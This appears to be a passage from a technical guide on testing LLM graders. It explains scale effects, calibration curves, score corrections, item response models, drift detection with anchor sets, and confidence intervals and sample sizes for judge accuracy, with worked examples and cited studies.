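Converting a range of ±1 on a scale from 0 to 10 into ±10 on a scale from 0 to 100 relies on graders treating the two scales as interchangeable. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether graders do this in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*. They had GPT-5-mini score the same 2,284 answers from six benchmarks on thirteen scales, changing nothing else. To compare the results, they converted each score to a percentage of the distance from its scale's minimum to its maximum.

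On the other twelve scales, 14.2% of the scores differed by more than 10 points from those on the scale from 0 to 5, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the average was 97.4 on the scale from 0 to 5, 93.3 on the ordinary scale from 0 to 10, and 89.9 on an unusual scale from 0.74 to 1.48. Some individual scores may have differed because of run-to-run variation, which a temperature of 0 reduces but doesn't always eliminate.

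The model's bias toward certain numbers partly explains this. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 58.5% of the answers received a 7.0. That score may have stood for nearly full marks, but it converts to only 80 out of 100. On the scale from 0 to 5, 78.9% of the answers received a 5, so a grader that always gave 5 would have matched the model exactly that often. The averages were also so close to the maximum that changing the scale could lower scores much more than it could raise them.

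Telling the model to give the maximum to a fully correct answer made its scores more stable. On the scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the share of maths answers whose scores moved by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. The prompts had no rubric to explain what each score meant, so a grader with five clear two-mark points may be less sensitive to the choice of scale. Rankings were much more stable than scores. When Kim and colleagues compared eight models' answers on two of the benchmarks, the models came in the same order on all six scales tested.

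People's scores may change with the scale too. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve people and six models score 150 items on three scales. The models' average scores agreed best with the people's on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale.

An acceptance range for one scale therefore can't be carried over unchanged to another. A tolerance of ±1 on the bread grader's scale corresponds to ±0.5 on a scale from 0 to 5, where a grader that gives whole marks could pass only by being exactly right. Keeping ±1 would double the tolerance relative to the scale, and random marks would fall within the range of an interior score 50% of the time instead of 27%. Even a correctly converted range may not fit, because changing the scale can shift the grader's scores. After such a change, the tester has to run the cases again and recalculate both the range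 and the trivial graders' pass rates.

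## Comparing given scores with known scores across the scale

A pass rate shows what share of a grader's scores fall within the acceptance range, but not whether the errors follow a pattern. To find out, the tester can plot the grader's average score against the known score, which gives the grader's calibration curve. A perfect grader's curve is a diagonal line, because answers worth 2 get 2 on average and answers worth 8 get 8.

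### Severity, compression and scatter

From full answers down to answers with no points, the compressed bread grader's averages were 8.8, 7.9, 6.9, 5.8, 4.9 and 4.1. Least squares, the usual way to fit a line, minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and these averages. The known scores $x$ average 5 and the given scores $y$ average 6.4, so the slope is

$$b = \frac{\sum (x-5)(y-6.4)}{\sum (x-5)^2} = \frac{33.6}{70} = 0.48,$$

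and the intercept is $6.4 - 0.48 \times 5 = 4.0$. The fitted line is therefore

$$\text{given score} = 4.0 + 0.48 \times \text{known score}.$$

All six averages lie within about 0.12 marks of it.

The grader's errors have three parts. Severity is a constant tendency to score too low or too high, and this grader scores 1.4 marks too high on average. Compression is a slope below one, and here each extra mark in the known score adds only 0.48 marks to the given score. Scatter is the spread of individual scores around the line, with a standard deviation of 1.5 marks in the earlier example.

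When the slope isn't one, the average error depends on which answers the tester chooses. This grader's line crosses the diagonal at $4.0/(1-0.48)$, or about 7.7. It marks answers above that point too low and answers below it too high, so it would look harsh in a class of excellent students and generous in a weak class. It would seem unbiased in a class whose answers average 7.7.

Compression can also change which answers pass. An answer worth 5, with two full points and half of another, gets $4.0 + 0.48 \times 5 = 6.4$ on average, which is above a pass mark of 6. With the scatter included, the grader passes about 61% of answers worth 5 and nearly a quarter of those worth 2.

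A summary figure can hide frequent errors at the ends of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a dementia screening task in which patients draw a clock and a clinician scores it from 0 to 5. The test used 597 drawings, about 100 for each score. GPT-5 was within one point of the human score on 92% of them, about the same as a vision model trained for the task. But it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings worth 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 drawings worth 5. Its slope was only 0.05 lower than the trained model's, so the slope alone would have made this problem look minor.

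Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 avoids extreme scores even when it can recognise extreme drawings. They base this on its giving the top score to 26 drawings with a known score of 4 but to only 22 with a known score of 5. But it might have done this because it couldn't tell the two groups apart. Showing it 30 scored examples raised its accuracy from 22% to 52% on drawings with a known score of 5, but only from 35% to 41% on those with a 0.

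The limits of the scale cause some flattening by themselves. The grader described earlier that made only random one-mark errors has a slope of 0.95 rather than 1, solely because it can't give marks below 0 or above 10.

### Correcting the scores

If the calibration line is known, the tester can turn it around to correct new scores:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{given score} - 4.0}{0.48}.$$

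A given score of 6.4 becomes 5, and 8.8 becomes 10. But dividing by 0.48 multiplies the scatter by about 2.1, so the standard deviation rises from 1.5 marks to 3.1. A full answer that happens to receive 7.3 instead of 8.8 gets a corrected score of 6.9. Some corrected scores also fall outside the scale. For example, a given score of 3 becomes −2.1.

For pass-or-fail decisions, the correction has the same effect as raising the pass mark from 6 to 6.9. Answers worth 5 pass 37% of the time instead of 61%. But answers worth 6 also pass less often, 50% of the time instead of 72%, and the grader is no better at telling the two apart.

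The tester could instead subtract the average error of 1.4 from every score, or fit a line that predicts the known score from the given one. The prediction line is $5 + 1.13 \times (\text{given score} - 6.4)$. It has the smallest average squared error of any straight-line correction on this ladder, because it pulls uncertain scores towards the ladder's average of 5. The table compares the methods, ignoring the limits of the scale. The last column gives the root mean square error when all six kinds of answer are equally common.

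| Correction | Average error, answers worth 0 | Average error, answers worth 10 | Typical error of one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +4.1 | −1.2 | 2.7 |
| Subtract 1.4 | +2.7 | −2.6 | 2.3 |
| Invert the line | +0.2 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| Predict the known score | +2.4 | −2.3 | 2.3 |

Inverting the line removes almost all the bias but makes individual scores less accurate. It suits averages over many answers, where the scatter cancels out. The constant correction works as well as prediction on individual scores here, but it more than doubles the average error on full answers. Prediction depends on the mix of answers. In a class where most answers are worth 8 or more, pulling scores towards 5 would mark nearly everyone down.

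A straight line can't fit a calibration curve that bends, so a linear correction leaves some error however many labels it is fitted on. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, Morandi (2026) simulated a strict grader with an S-shaped curve by altering GPT-4's 1-to-5 scores for 1,700 answers. Morandi fitted the corrections on an anchor set, a fixed set of items with trusted scores. With 100 anchors, a linear correction cut the mean absolute error from 0.74 to 0.36. With 1,500 anchors, the error was still 0.36. A small neural network reached 0.34 with 100 anchors and 0.32 with 1,500. The bend therefore added little error in this case, and labeling 1,400 more items would be a lot of work to remove it.

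Monotone corrections can follow a bend in the relationship between given and trusted scores, since they require only that a higher given score never leads to a lower corrected score. The best-known method, isotonic regression, replaces each given score with the average trusted score of the anchors that received it, and merges neighbouring scores if their averages are in the wrong order. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used it to correct the scores of a panel of overly strict model graders against 330 scores from medical experts. The correction raised the panel's scores but also narrowed their range, because the scale stopped at 5.

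Quantile matching is another monotone method. An answer at the 80th percentile of the grader's scores gets the score at the 80th percentile of the human scores. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen compared 17 corrections in *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026), using five datasets with scores from 1 to 5. Quantile matching ranked first overall and reduced the median error by 31%, to 0.53 points. For corrections fitted in one go, using ten times as many anchors reduced the error by only about 4%. None of the methods worked well on the dataset where each item had its own rubric, so a correction for the bread question probably shouldn't be applied to other questions.

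A monotone correction can't separate answers that the grader scored the same. Such ties are common, as Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*. On a scale from 1 to 5, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the better of two answers a higher score in 50% of pairs and the same score in 43%. Girrbach and colleagues recommend averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the model assigns to each. For example, if the model gives a score of 8 a probability of 60% and a score of 9 a probability of 40%, the weighted average is 8.4. Weighted averages improved average accuracy on pairs of answers by up to five percentage points.

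### When noisy labels look like compression

If the tester plots a grader's scores against teachers' marks instead of known scores, the curve can look compressed even when the grader is perfect. Answers that a teacher gave 10 include some that were worth 8 or 9 and got a lucky mark, so a perfect grader's average for this group is below 10. Answers with very low marks include some that were worth more and got an unlucky mark, so a perfect grader's average for that group is above the teacher's mark.

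The size of this effect depends on the reliability of the labels, which is the share of their variance that comes from real differences in quality. If the teachers' errors are unrelated to the answers' quality and to the grader's errors, then

$$\text{observed slope} = \text{true slope} \times \text{reliability}.$$

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses 258 essays by English learners, which two trained raters scored from 1 to 5 on six traits. A line predicting one rater's scores from the other's has a slope of 0.50, purely because the raters disagree. Five automated graders had slopes between 0.29 and 0.44 against the two raters' average.

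Comparing these slopes with 0.50 would slightly understate the raters' reliability, because an average of two scores is more reliable than one score. The usual formula puts the average's reliability at $2 \times 0.50/(1+0.50)$, or 0.67, so a grader with no compression would have a slope of about 0.67. Dividing the observed slopes by 0.67 gives true slopes of about 0.43 to 0.66. The grades are therefore compressed, but much less than the observed slopes suggest.

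The same graders also scored about a level too low. When Rao and Callison-Burch added one level to every score, exact agreement with the raters rose from 13–30% to 47–60%. The raters agreed with each other 51% of the time. The correction made the graders look about as accurate as people without changing their slopes, apart from the effect of the scale's limits. It didn't work reliably on other material. For one criterion, whether a chatbot's reply was engaging, adding a level raised agreement from at most 27% to at least 69% on one set of conversations but lowered it on another, though the criterion was worded identically.

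Constructed cases avoid the effect of noisy labels because the tester sets the known scores, but only if those scores are right. Suppose a model removes points from the bread answer and each removal has a 10% chance of failing. An answer with a known score of $k$ is then worth $1 + 0.9k$ on average. Even a perfect grader would appear to have a slope of 0.9 and to score weak answers too high, because the known scores are wrong.

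Ladders that fix only the order of the answers don't determine a slope. If a grader gives 9, 7 and 3 to answers with mild, moderate and severe damage, its slope is 1 if the answers deserve 9, 7 and 3, but 0.75 if they deserve 9, 5 and 1. Numbering the levels of damage 1, 2 and 3 doesn't help, because that assumes the steps are equal.

The tester can still compare two graders on such a ladder, but can't tell which is right. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) had a person and a language model score 20 pairs of program listings, one raw and one cleaned up. The two graders ranked the listings similarly, but the cleaned-up code's lead was 2.8 times as large in the model's scores. The comparison doesn't show whether the model overstated the improvement or the person understated it.

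### A pre-registered audit of 12 graders

Sunkavalli measured severity and compression in 12 language models from four providers, using 2,377 essays. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data. The essays comprised 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian secondary school exam marked from 0 to 1,000, and 1,400 English school essays in four sets. The models scored each essay at least three times. The calls cost about $460 in total.

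On the Brazilian essays, all the models had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56. But Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them, a difference of 219 points that correlation doesn't measure. The human marks come from practice websites that don't document their markers, so it is uncertain how strict each model is in absolute terms, but the difference between the models doesn't depend on those marks.

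Trained human markers differ much less in severity than the models. On the English essays, the average scores of the most generous and the harshest models were 15% to 33% of the scale apart, compared with about 1% for the two human markers. A group of 11 models will have a wider range than two people, but the standard deviation of the models' severity was still 8 to 15 times as large as the human markers'. Rewording the English rubric considerably changed the order of the models from harshest to most generous (Kendall's $\tau$ = 0.56), whereas rewording the Portuguese one hardly changed it (0.89).

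The models also seemed to compress the Brazilian scores heavily. They gave the weakest fifth of essays 62 points too many and the strongest fifth 216 too few. Noisy human marks would produce the same pattern, so Sunkavalli checked for compression on the English essays, which two people had marked independently. Sunkavalli grouped these essays by the first marker's score and measured the models' errors against the second marker's, which the first marker's errors didn't affect. All 11 models still showed compression on two of the four sets. There was none on the third, and on the fourth, which contained long narratives, most models exaggerated the differences between essays. Because the results varied this much between sets, compression needs to be measured on one's own material.

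After the registered analyses, Sunkavalli tested several corrections on Brazilian essays not used to fit them. The table shows the root mean square error, averaged over the models.

| Correction | Anchor essays | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 191 |
| Constant | 10 | 167 |
| Constant | 30 | 162 |
| Constant | 100 | 160 |
| Linear | 100 | 154 |
| Quantile matching | 100 | 178 |

Thirty anchors worked nearly as well as 100, and the linear correction's advantage was too small to be certain. Sunkavalli attributes quantile matching's poor result to overfitting, but more anchors would probably not have helped much. The human marks had a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 180 points, and their correlation $r$ with the models' scores was about 0.52. The best possible line would have an error of $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, or about 154 points. A correction that restores the full spread of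 the human marks would have an error of about $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$, or 176 points, even with unlimited data. Subasic and colleagues probably ranked quantile matching higher partly because they also measured how well the spread of the corrected scores matched that of the human scores.

Correction didn't make the models reliable enough to decide who passes. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. A constant correction based on 100 anchors changed these figures to 10% and 16%, so about a quarter of the decisions were still wrong.

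The audit also looked for halo, where a good or bad overall impression affects the score for every criterion. Its first comparison suggested that models had more halo than trained people, but a comparison on the same essays and criteria reversed this, so it remains unclear which has more. Scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the models' halo. The bread grader could likewise mark each of its five points separately.

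### Using an anchor set to notice version changes

A provider can replace the model behind a grader with a new version that marks differently. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays.

| Change of model | Shift in average score (points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
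| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would see its average score fall by 133 points even if its students wrote just as well as before. Fitting a separate constant correction for each version, with 100 human-marked essays, removed this false decline on average. In a single use, the remaining error was within about 13 points 95% of the time.

To detect such a shift, the tester can have both versions score the same 20 essays and run a paired t-test on the differences. Pairing removes the variation in quality between essays. The differences had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, so their average over 20 essays has a standard error of about 10 to 23 points. In simulations that repeatedly drew 20 essays from the data, the test detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. The fifth, Opus's 19-point shift, was too small for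 a 20-essay test and needed about 100 essays. When the version hadn't changed, the test raised a false alarm about 5% of the time, so a tester who runs it every week can expect two or three false alarms a year.

Agreement with human marks also changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that a new version could change severity without changing agreement. Monitoring agreement can therefore detect changes too, but it needs more essays and doesn't show whether the new version is harsher or more generous.

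The answers in the ladder can serve as anchors for the bread grader, and no teacher has to mark them. The anchors should cover the whole scale. If every anchor were worth about 7.7, replacing the compressed grader with a perfect one wouldn't change the average score, so the test would miss a major change.

### Item response models

A straight line describes the average score at each level of quality. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, instead models the probability of each possible score. Its many-facet Rasch model, as Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) explain in *Rating the Raters*, gives separate numbers to the work, the criterion and the grader:

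$$\log\frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k.$$

For the bread grader, $\theta_n$ is the quality of answer $n$, $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of rubric point $i$, $\alpha_j$ is the severity of grader $j$, and $\tau_k$ is the threshold for getting $k$ marks on a point instead of $k-1$. If the right-hand side is 0.5 for the second mark, the odds of two marks rather than one are $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.6 to 1. For a grader one unit more severe, the odds fall to $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.6 to 1.

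The model is useful when graders have marked different answers, because it can distinguish a harsh grader from a weak set of answers as long as the sets overlap. In Sunkavalli's audit, every grader marked the same Brazilian essays, and the fitted model ranked the graders by severity in the same order as their simple averages did. A tester who runs every grader on every constructed case therefore learns little more about severity from the model than from simple averages.

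The thresholds can reveal problems that don't show up in averages. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate how hateful social media comments were, using ten items. On the items about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds were out of order, which means that at least one answer option was not the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness. The models still agreed closely on the violence item. A bread grader that almost never gives one mark for a half-made point would have the same problem.

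Sachdeva and Boudol compared models with people by fixing the comments' scores and the items' difficulties at values estimated from human ratings. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) instead fits separate Rasch models to human and automated graders of summaries. Severities from separate fits have no common zero point, so they can't show directly whether the automated graders are harsher than people.

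The standard Rasch model assumes that all graders are equally consistent, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out is often unrealistic. The graded response model drops this assumption. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use this form, where $Y$ is the score:

$$P(Y \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\theta-\beta_k)}}.$$

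Here $\alpha$ is discrimination, not severity. When it is low, quality has little effect on the score compared with the scatter. The threshold $\beta_k$ is the quality at which the grader is as likely to give a score of $k$ or more as a score below $k$. Compression spreads the thresholds apart, because quality must rise by about two marks before the bread grader with compressed scores gives one more mark.

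Both models usually estimate quality from the graders' own scores, so if a grader consistently rewards length, length will raise the estimated quality. Choi and colleagues found how misleading such estimates can be when seven language models rated AI-generated images. Consistent differences between images, rather than estimation error, accounted for between 80% and 96% of the variance in estimated quality, which would normally count as excellent reliability. Yet the language models' ratings had almost no correlation with people's. Constructed cases can expose this kind of error because their known scores don't come from the grader.

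## How many cases are needed

In RAND's tests on agent records, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the 16 degraded records (69%), while the other three graders each caught 14 (88%). The *Judge Reliability Harness* suggests that Claude misses more of the subtle violations. But the difference is only three records, and the graders might have ranked differently on another set of 16.

### A range for the true pass rate

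A grader's true pass rate is the share of cases it would get right if a tester could keep making them by the same method forever. A test on 16 cases only estimates that rate. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated so that if the tester repeated the test many times with new cases, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that people often misread this as a 95% probability that one particular range contains the true rate.

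For pass rates, a good choice is the interval that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. If the true rate is $\theta$, the pass rate on $n$ cases has a standard error of $\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/n}$. Wilson's interval contains every $\theta$ that lies within $z$ of these standard errors from the observed rate $\hat p$:

$$|\hat p - \theta| \le z\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}},$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality in $\theta$. If the grader got $k$ of the $n$ cases right, the ends of the interval are

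$$\frac{k + z^2/2 \pm z\sqrt{k(n-k)/n + z^2/4}}{n+z^2}.$$

For 14 out of 16, the interval runs from 64% to 97%. The lower end is 64% because, if that were the true rate, the standard error would be 12 points and the observed 87.5% would be 1.96 standard errors too high. For 11 out of 16, the interval runs from 44% to 86%. A true rate of 75% would fit both results, so the test doesn't establish that Claude is worse.

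More cases narrow the interval, but slowly. The table assumes a grader that passes 90% of its cases.

| Cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 200 | 85% to 93% |
| 400 | 87% to 93% |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many cases. A tester who only needs to know that the grader gets more than 75% of cases right could stop at 50 cases, but showing that it gets more than 85% right would take about 200.

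### Why the usual formula fails

Many textbooks teach a simpler interval, named after Abraham Wald:

$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The formula relies on the central limit theorem (the "CLT" in Bowyer and colleagues' title), under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. With 16 cases and a high pass rate, the approximation is poor. For 14 out of 16, the formula gives an interval of 71% to 104%. For 16 out of 16, it gives 100% to 100%, although a test this short can't prove a grader perfect. Wilson's interval for 16 out of 16 starts at 81%.

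Wald's formula estimates the standard error from the observed rate, so a lucky test produces both a pass rate that is too high and an interval that is too narrow. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, a 2026 paper on flawed benchmark tasks, uses Wilson's interval to avoid this problem, because many of the rates it reports are close to zero.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with known true rates. Even with 100 cases, Wald's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson's intervals did well at every sample size, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all true rates as equally likely. For 14 out of 16, the Bayesian interval is 64% to 96%, almost the same as Wilson's.

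In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran further simulations for tests with 15 to 100 cases and also recommends Wilson's interval for a single pass rate. Both papers warn against the bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly resamples the observed results, because its intervals are too narrow in small tests. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 cases. Most of RAND's other tests, with about ten items each, would fall below that limit.

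### When a grader makes no errors

If a grader makes no errors on $n$ cases, its true error rate $p$ could still be above zero. The calculation that shows how many items to read also gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, a grader that makes no errors on 30 cases could still have an error rate of about 10%. With no errors on 300 cases, the rate could still be about 1%.

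In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) had a language model imitate software tools, such as a flight-booking service, and tested a grader that checked whether each response was right for the request. They reported a false positive rate of 0%, where a false positive is an invalid response that the grader accepted. People checked 200 of the 698 test cases by hand, and a program checked the rest. The authors count 680 correct verdicts but only nine errors, which would make 689 correct. The higher number fits their reported accuracy of 99%.

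Only invalid responses can produce false positives. Castellani and colleagues don't say how many there were, but the number can be estimated from their design. For the 200 cases checked by hand, they wrote two or three invalid responses for each of three kinds of failure and one valid response for each of three kinds of success. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of these responses, or about 133 to 150, were therefore invalid. The imitated tools were right in 98% of the other 498 cases, so about ten of those responses were invalid. That makes about 143 to 160 invalid responses in total, so by the rule of three, the false positive rate could be as high as about 2%.

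The limit could be much higher. Castellani and colleagues also checked 200 responses by hand to test the imitated tools, and 94% were correct. If these were the same 200 cases used to test the grader, they included only about 22 invalid responses, and the grader's false positive rate could be as high as 13%. It seems less likely that the cases were the same, because Castellani and colleagues describe the grader's cases as deliberately crafted.

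A miss rate of at most 2% is low enough for the way the grader was used. It judged another 3,324 responses and rejected 215 as invalid. If it missed 2% of the invalid responses, it let through only four or five.

### Several cases from one answer

The rule of three and Wilson's formula assume that cases are independent, meaning that an error on one doesn't make an error on another more likely. Cases made from the same original often break this assumption. Suppose a bread answer includes a sentence worth two marks, saying that yeast "works faster at 30 °C than at 10 °C", and the grader gives no marks for it. Every rung that keeps this sentence will then get a score two marks too low, so six rungs from this answer can produce several errors with a single cause.

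The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures how similar the results within a group are. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. At 0, rungs from the same answer are no more alike than rungs from different answers. At 1, the grader gets either all the rungs of an answer right or all of them wrong. The formula that converted correlated graders into an equivalent number of independent ones also works for cases. With $m$ cases per group, the variance of the pass rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

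$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{DEFF}}.$$

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) explains that the formula comes from Leslie Kish's 1960s work on surveys, and that the interval widens by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

Suppose a tester makes six rungs from each of 20 bread answers, and $\rho$ is 0.5. The design effect is $1 + 5 \times 0.5 = 3.5$, so the 120 cases give about as much information as 34 independent ones. If the grader passes 90% of them, the interval is 76% to 96%, compared with 83% to 94% for 120 independent cases. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that putting the smaller number into an ordinary formula is only a rough correction, but it is much better than none.

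The tester can get more information from 120 cases by using more originals.

| Originals | Rungs from each | Independent cases they are worth ($\rho$ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 34 |
| 40 | 3 | 60 |
| 60 | 2 | 80 |
| 120 | 1 | 120 |

However, using several rungs from one answer helps when measuring the drop in score between them. Whatever is peculiar to that answer affects both scores, so subtracting one from the other removes it. If the scores on two rungs have a correlation of 0.5, 20 answers scored at both rungs give as precise an estimate of the average drop as 80 different answers, 40 at each rung.

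Cases within real groups can be far more alike than this. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, contains thousands of questions generated from rules, with about 45 questions per rule. The average correlation between questions from the same rule was 0.896, so the benchmark gave only about as much information as 130 independent questions. For a model that got 75% right, accounting for this correlation raised the margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5.

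Another way to allow for groups is to resample whole originals. The tester draws 20 answers at random from the 20 originals, allowing repeats, and includes all six rungs of each answer drawn. The tester then calculates the pass rate and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of these pass rates forms the interval. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) resampled groups of related trials this way, and its intervals for individual models were typically about four times as wide as Wilson's.

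This method also works for calibration slopes and rank correlations, which have no simple formula like Wilson's. But it is a bootstrap whose sample size is the number of originals, so with only 20 originals the interval will probably be too narrow. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small grouped tests, only a Bayesian model that represented the groups gave reliable intervals. A simpler option is to calculate one pass rate per original and treat the 20 rates as the data.

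### More cases or more calls

Calling the grader ten times on each case produces ten times as many scores but no new cases. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models judge whether answers in the VerifyBench benchmark were correct, ten times per answer. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt, the ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Treating them as ten separate cases understated the standard error by a factor of almost three at the median.

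Suppose the tester can make 200 calls, and repeated verdicts on the same case have a correlation of 0.7. Ten calls on each of 20 cases give about as much information as 27 independent verdicts, while one call on each of 200 cases gives as much as 200. Building and checking a new case takes more work than making another call, so one call per case isn't always the best balance, but extra calls can't make up for having only 20 cases.

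A report should also state what it counts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which found a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. The model answered each prompt five times, for a total of 1,640 responses, but the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses.

### Comparing two graders on the same cases

McNemar's test compares two graders on the same cases. It uses only the cases where exactly one grader is right, because cases that both get right or both get wrong don't help to separate them. If the graders are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that is right, as in a coin toss. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) calculates the p-value directly from these coin-toss probabilities, because the usual approximation is unreliable when the graders disagree on only a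 few cases.

GPT-4o missed two of RAND's 16 degraded records and Claude Opus 4.5 missed five. RAND published only these totals, so the number of records both graders missed could be zero, one or two.

| Both missed | Only GPT-4o missed | Only Claude missed | Exact p-value | Mid-p value | GPT-4o's lead, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.13 | −6 to 40 points |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.22 | −11 to 44 points |
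| 0 | 2 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.29 | −15 to 48 points |

None of these results comes close to significance. The mid-p value, which Arawjo recommends for small tests, counts only half the probability of the exact result observed, because the ordinary exact test is too cautious. For the last column, Arawjo recommends an interval by Bonett and Price. If $b$ is the number of cases that only the first grader got right and $c$ the number that only the second got right, the interval is

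$$\tilde d \pm z\sqrt{\frac{1}{n+2}\left(\frac{b+c+2}{n+2} - \tilde d^2\right)}, \qquad \tilde d = \frac{b-c}{n+2}.$$

Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method for paired results. In Arawjo's simulations, Bonett and Price's interval was more reliable in the worst cases and much faster to calculate.

If the same proportions held in a larger test, the exact p-value would fall below 0.05 with 32 records for the first row of the table and 64 for the last. A new sample could easily show a smaller gap, so a tester who wants a good chance of detecting the difference should plan for more records.

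Comparing several graders raises the chance of a false alarm. Four graders form six pairs, and six independent tests at the 5% level would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. The tests aren't independent when all the graders mark the same cases, so the simplest correction, dividing 5% by six, is stricter than necessary. Arawjo recommends methods that account for the overlap.

For scores from 0 to 10, the tester can calculate how far each grader's score is from the known score on each case, subtract one grader's error from the other's, and apply the Wilcoxon test to the differences. If several cases come from the same original, the tester should average their differences first. When *DiagnosticIQ* compared its top two models both ways, treating every question as independent made the p-value about three times too small.

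### Estimating several effects at once

Separate tests become awkward when scores depend on several things, such as the grader, the model that wrote the answer and the question. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, propose a regression model that estimates these effects together. For each possible score $j$, it models the odds of a score above $j$:

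$$\log\frac{P(\text{score} > j)}{P(\text{score} \le j)} = \phi - c_j,$$

$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{grader}} + \beta_{\text{model}} + \beta_{\text{question}} + \beta_{\text{grader, question}}.$$

The cutpoints $c_j$ work like the thresholds in item response models. They don't have to be evenly spaced, so the step from 3 to 4 can differ in size from the step from 8 to 9. The last term allows a grader to be unusually harsh or generous on one question. If a teacher gives 8 or more half the time, an automated grader whose $\phi$ is one unit lower gives 8 or more 27% of the time.

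Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the method on simulated data. A researcher and an automated grader both mark 100 answers, half from each of two language models. One regression shows that the automated grader is harsher than the researcher and that the first language model writes better answers. Adding a second automated grader and a term for each combination of grader and model makes it possible to test whether graders favour their own model family. The estimates suggested that they do, but were too uncertain to be conclusive.

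The regression can also help explain disagreement between graders. In another simulation, a standard measure of agreement was below zero, which normally means that graders agree less than chance would predict. When Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average harshness from the model's predictions, agreement rose substantially. The graders had mostly judged the answers similarly but used different parts of the scale.

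A tester could adapt the regression to the bread ladder by adding the known score. Each original answer would get its own effect, to account for the similarity between its rungs. The tester should also let the effect of the known score differ between graders. Otherwise the model allows graders to differ only in severity, and would fit a compressed grader badly.

The method is Bayesian, so it combines the data with initial assumptions about the likely size of each effect. With 20 originals and many effects, those assumptions can strongly influence the results. The regression also can't separate effects that always occur together. If the tester removes the gluten point only from short answers, no analysis can show whether the grader reacted to the missing point or the length.

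### What the interval leaves out

A confidence interval accounts for chance in drawing cases from a particular source, so its meaning depends on that source. In its report AI 800-3 (2026), NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider range of questions the benchmark represents, and explains that each needs its own estimate of uncertainty. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) ran language models 30 times in each version of a single scenario. When a model behaved the same way all 30 times, the Wilson interval for the rate of that behavior started at 89%, but the paper points out that this result does not apply to other scenarios.

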